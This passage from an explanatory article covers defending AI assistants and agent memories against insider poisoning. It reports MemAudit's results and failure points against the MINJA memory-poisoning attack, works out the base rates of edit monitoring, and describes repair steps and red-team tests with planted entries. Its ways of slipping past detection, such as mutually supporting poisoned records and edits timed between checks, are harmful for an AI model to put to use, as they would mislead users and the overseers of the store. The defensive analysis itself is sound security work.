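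MemAudit adds a second measure, contradiction with other memories on the same subject. It weights influence at 0.6 and contradiction at 0.4, then removes the memories with the highest combined scores.

Tan and colleagues tested this audit on MINJA, the attack that poisons a memory through ordinary questions. When poisoned records made up 20% of the memory, the audit cut the attack's success rate on multiple-choice questions from 70% to 0% with GPT-4o, from 50% to 0% with GPT-4o-mini and from 70% to 10% with DeepSeek. In an online shop, with 15% of records poisoned, it cut the rate from 80–83% to 0% for all three models. With GPT-4o on the multiple-choice questions, checking only for influence would have left a success rate of 32%, and checking only for contradiction would have left 46%.

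The audit protected far less when the poisoned share was slightly higher. At 25%, the attack succeeded on 40% to 70% of the multiple-choice questions after the audit. At 24% in the shop, it succeeded 80% to 87% of the time. At these levels, the poisoned records supported one another, so they no longer looked out of place and removing one had little effect. Tan and colleagues suggest restoring an earlier copy of the whole memory when this happens.

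The 0% results are probably optimistic. With GPT-4o on the multiple-choice questions, a weight of 0.6 gave 0%, but 0.4 gave 34% and 0.8 gave 29%. The researchers measured these on the same tasks as the main result. They also scored harm using the attack's trigger word and target, which a real investigator would have to work out from complaints. For DeepSeek at a poisoned share of 20%, one table lists 10% and another lists 0%.

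The contradiction measure would also work poorly on Dan's edit. If one page gives 200 euros and another gives 2,000, each contradicts the other equally, so the measure can't show which is wrong. If only one page gives the figure, no other page contradicts it.

### The base-rate problem in monitoring edits

These methods start only after someone notices a bad answer. A company could instead watch for unusual edits, such as a change at 3 a.m. or a burst of similar entries from one account. Roy and Basu describe MEMSHIELD, a system that looks for memories written close together, by the same writer or in the same context. Dan's single edit during working hours has none of these features.

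Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when malicious edits are rare. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose staff make 100,000 edits a year and 5 are malicious. The detector flags 90% of malicious edits and 1% of honest ones. The chance that a flagged edit is malicious is

(0.90 × 5) / (0.90 × 5 + 0.01 × 99,995) = 4.5 / 1,004.5 = 0.4%

The company therefore gets about 1,000 false alarms along with 4 or 5 true ones. If it monitors only the entries that agents use for decisions, it checks 2,000 of the edits, including 4 of the malicious ones.

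| | All edits | High-impact entries only |
|---|---|---|
| Edits monitored | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| Malicious edits flagged, on average | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| Honest edits flagged | 1,000 | 20 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 0.4% | 15% |
| Work at ten minutes per alarm | 167 hours | 4 hours |

The narrower monitor misses the fifth malicious edit, but its reviewers have time to examine each alarm properly. Reviewers who find nothing in the first 200 alarms are unlikely to read the next 800 with care.

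A 90% detection rate is optimistic for edits like Dan's, since filters based on embeddings missed almost all of Patil's altered figures. A simple rule that alerts the finance department whenever anyone changes a number would suit the refund page better. It needs no estimate of what is unusual, and the finance department knows the right figure.

Research on real insiders offers limited help with false alarms. CERT's case collection has no comparison group of honest employees, so researchers can't use it to calculate how many discontented people never do harm. Companies seldom release real activity logs, so researchers often test detectors on simulated ones, and the resulting false-alarm rates may not hold for real employees.

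Finding a wrong figure also doesn't prove intent, because many will be typing errors.

### Staff privacy

The records needed for an investigation also reveal a lot about employees. Maria's prompts may include questions about sick leave, a difficult customer or a colleague's performance. The warning signs in the CERT cases, such as foreign travel, are even more personal. A company that fed these signs into a detector would be monitoring many unhappy employees, very few of whom would be dangerous.

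Monitoring important entries is less intrusive than monitoring people. To check a change to the refund limit, a reviewer needs the old figure, the new figure and the evidence for the change. The reviewer doesn't need Dan's travel history, and may not need his name unless the figure turns out to be wrong.

Storing full prompts is harder to avoid, since an investigator can't reliably rerun an answer without them. A company can encrypt them, require two people to approve opening them and limit each search to one incident. Deleting prompts after 30 days protects staff, but it may destroy evidence too early, as the organizations in the Ponemon study took an average of 67 days to contain an insider incident. One compromise is to keep full prompts only for runs that moved money or changed records, and just the page and version numbers for the rest.

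A log shows which account made an edit, but the culprit may have used a colleague's login. Before accusing the account's owner, the company should check whether the owner was the person who logged in, and let them explain the change.

### Repairing the store

To repair the store, the organization first saves a copy of the poisoned entry and its history as evidence, and locks the account that made the edit if it might be used again. Someone then checks the figure with the finance department before restoring the correct text, because the previous version could be wrong too.

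The index also needs updating, because Copilot briefly kept using deleted files. The simplest check is to ask the original question again, in several wordings, and look at both the answer and the retrieved versions. Some systems also save a model's intermediate calculations on a text for reuse. These need clearing too, because Lin and colleagues cite an experiment in which reusing saved calculations led to different decisions from reading the same text afresh.

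Copies are harder to find. Dan's figure may now be in a training guide, a meeting summary and three agent memories, none of which change when someone corrects the wiki. Searching for "2,000 euros" finds exact copies but misses "two thousand" or a worked example with a refund of 1,500. The retrieval log lists every run that read version 48, so the company can also check what each of those runs wrote.

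Lin and colleagues describe a study in which agents had learned new skills from harmful earlier ones. Removing only the harmful originals recovered little of the lost performance. Also removing every skill descended from them recovered more, but not all of it. This second repair relied on perfect knowledge of which skills came from which, and few companies will have that.

Restoring a snapshot of the whole store avoids tracing every copy, but it also discards every honest edit made since the snapshot and can bring back personal data that the company later had to erase. Those drawbacks may be acceptable for a small agent memory with many poisoned records, but for a wiki with 1,000 edits a week, restoring the affected pages one by one is usually better.

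The last step is to revisit decisions that relied on the poisoned entry. The company can use the retrieval log to list every answer that used the false limit between June 3 and June 13, and start with those that led to payments. It should also tell the support staff about the error, because Maria may still remember the limit as 2,000 euros even after the index is updated. If the poisoned entry was an instruction file, the list must include code that agents wrote while the file was in force.

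### Testing the process with planted entries

A company can test these procedures by planting a harmless false entry. For example, the security team could add a refund limit for a nonexistent product, which no customer or employee would rely on. A tester then asks the assistant about the product, reports the answer as wrong and leaves the investigators to trace it. The security team measures how long the investigators take to find the edit, its author and every copy of the entry.

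The exercise should include cases that defeat the published methods. In one test, the team puts the same lie in two entries. In another, it restores the correct text before reporting the bad answer. A third could pass the lie through an agent's memory to check whether the records still identify the person who supplied it.

The team running these tests should keep a sealed list of the planted entries, disconnect tools that could make payments or send anything, and set a date for removing every entry and its copies. A manager outside the team should approve the list, since a real insider could otherwise claim that a malicious edit was a test.

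Success on a few planted entries is weak evidence that investigators rarely fail. If they trace all of 20 planted entries, their true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, because at that rate they would have about a 5% chance of 20 successes in a row (0.86²⁰ = 0.05). Planted entries also measure only detection, so to estimate false alarms the company has to count how many ordinary edits its monitor flags.

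For a cheaper daily test, software can ask the assistant a fixed list of important questions, such as what the refund limit is, and compare its answers with figures the finance department keeps elsewhere. A test every morning could have caught Dan's edit on June 4, eight days before the payment, without monitoring any employee. The test covers only the listed questions, and an insider who knows the schedule could change the page after one test and restore it before the next.
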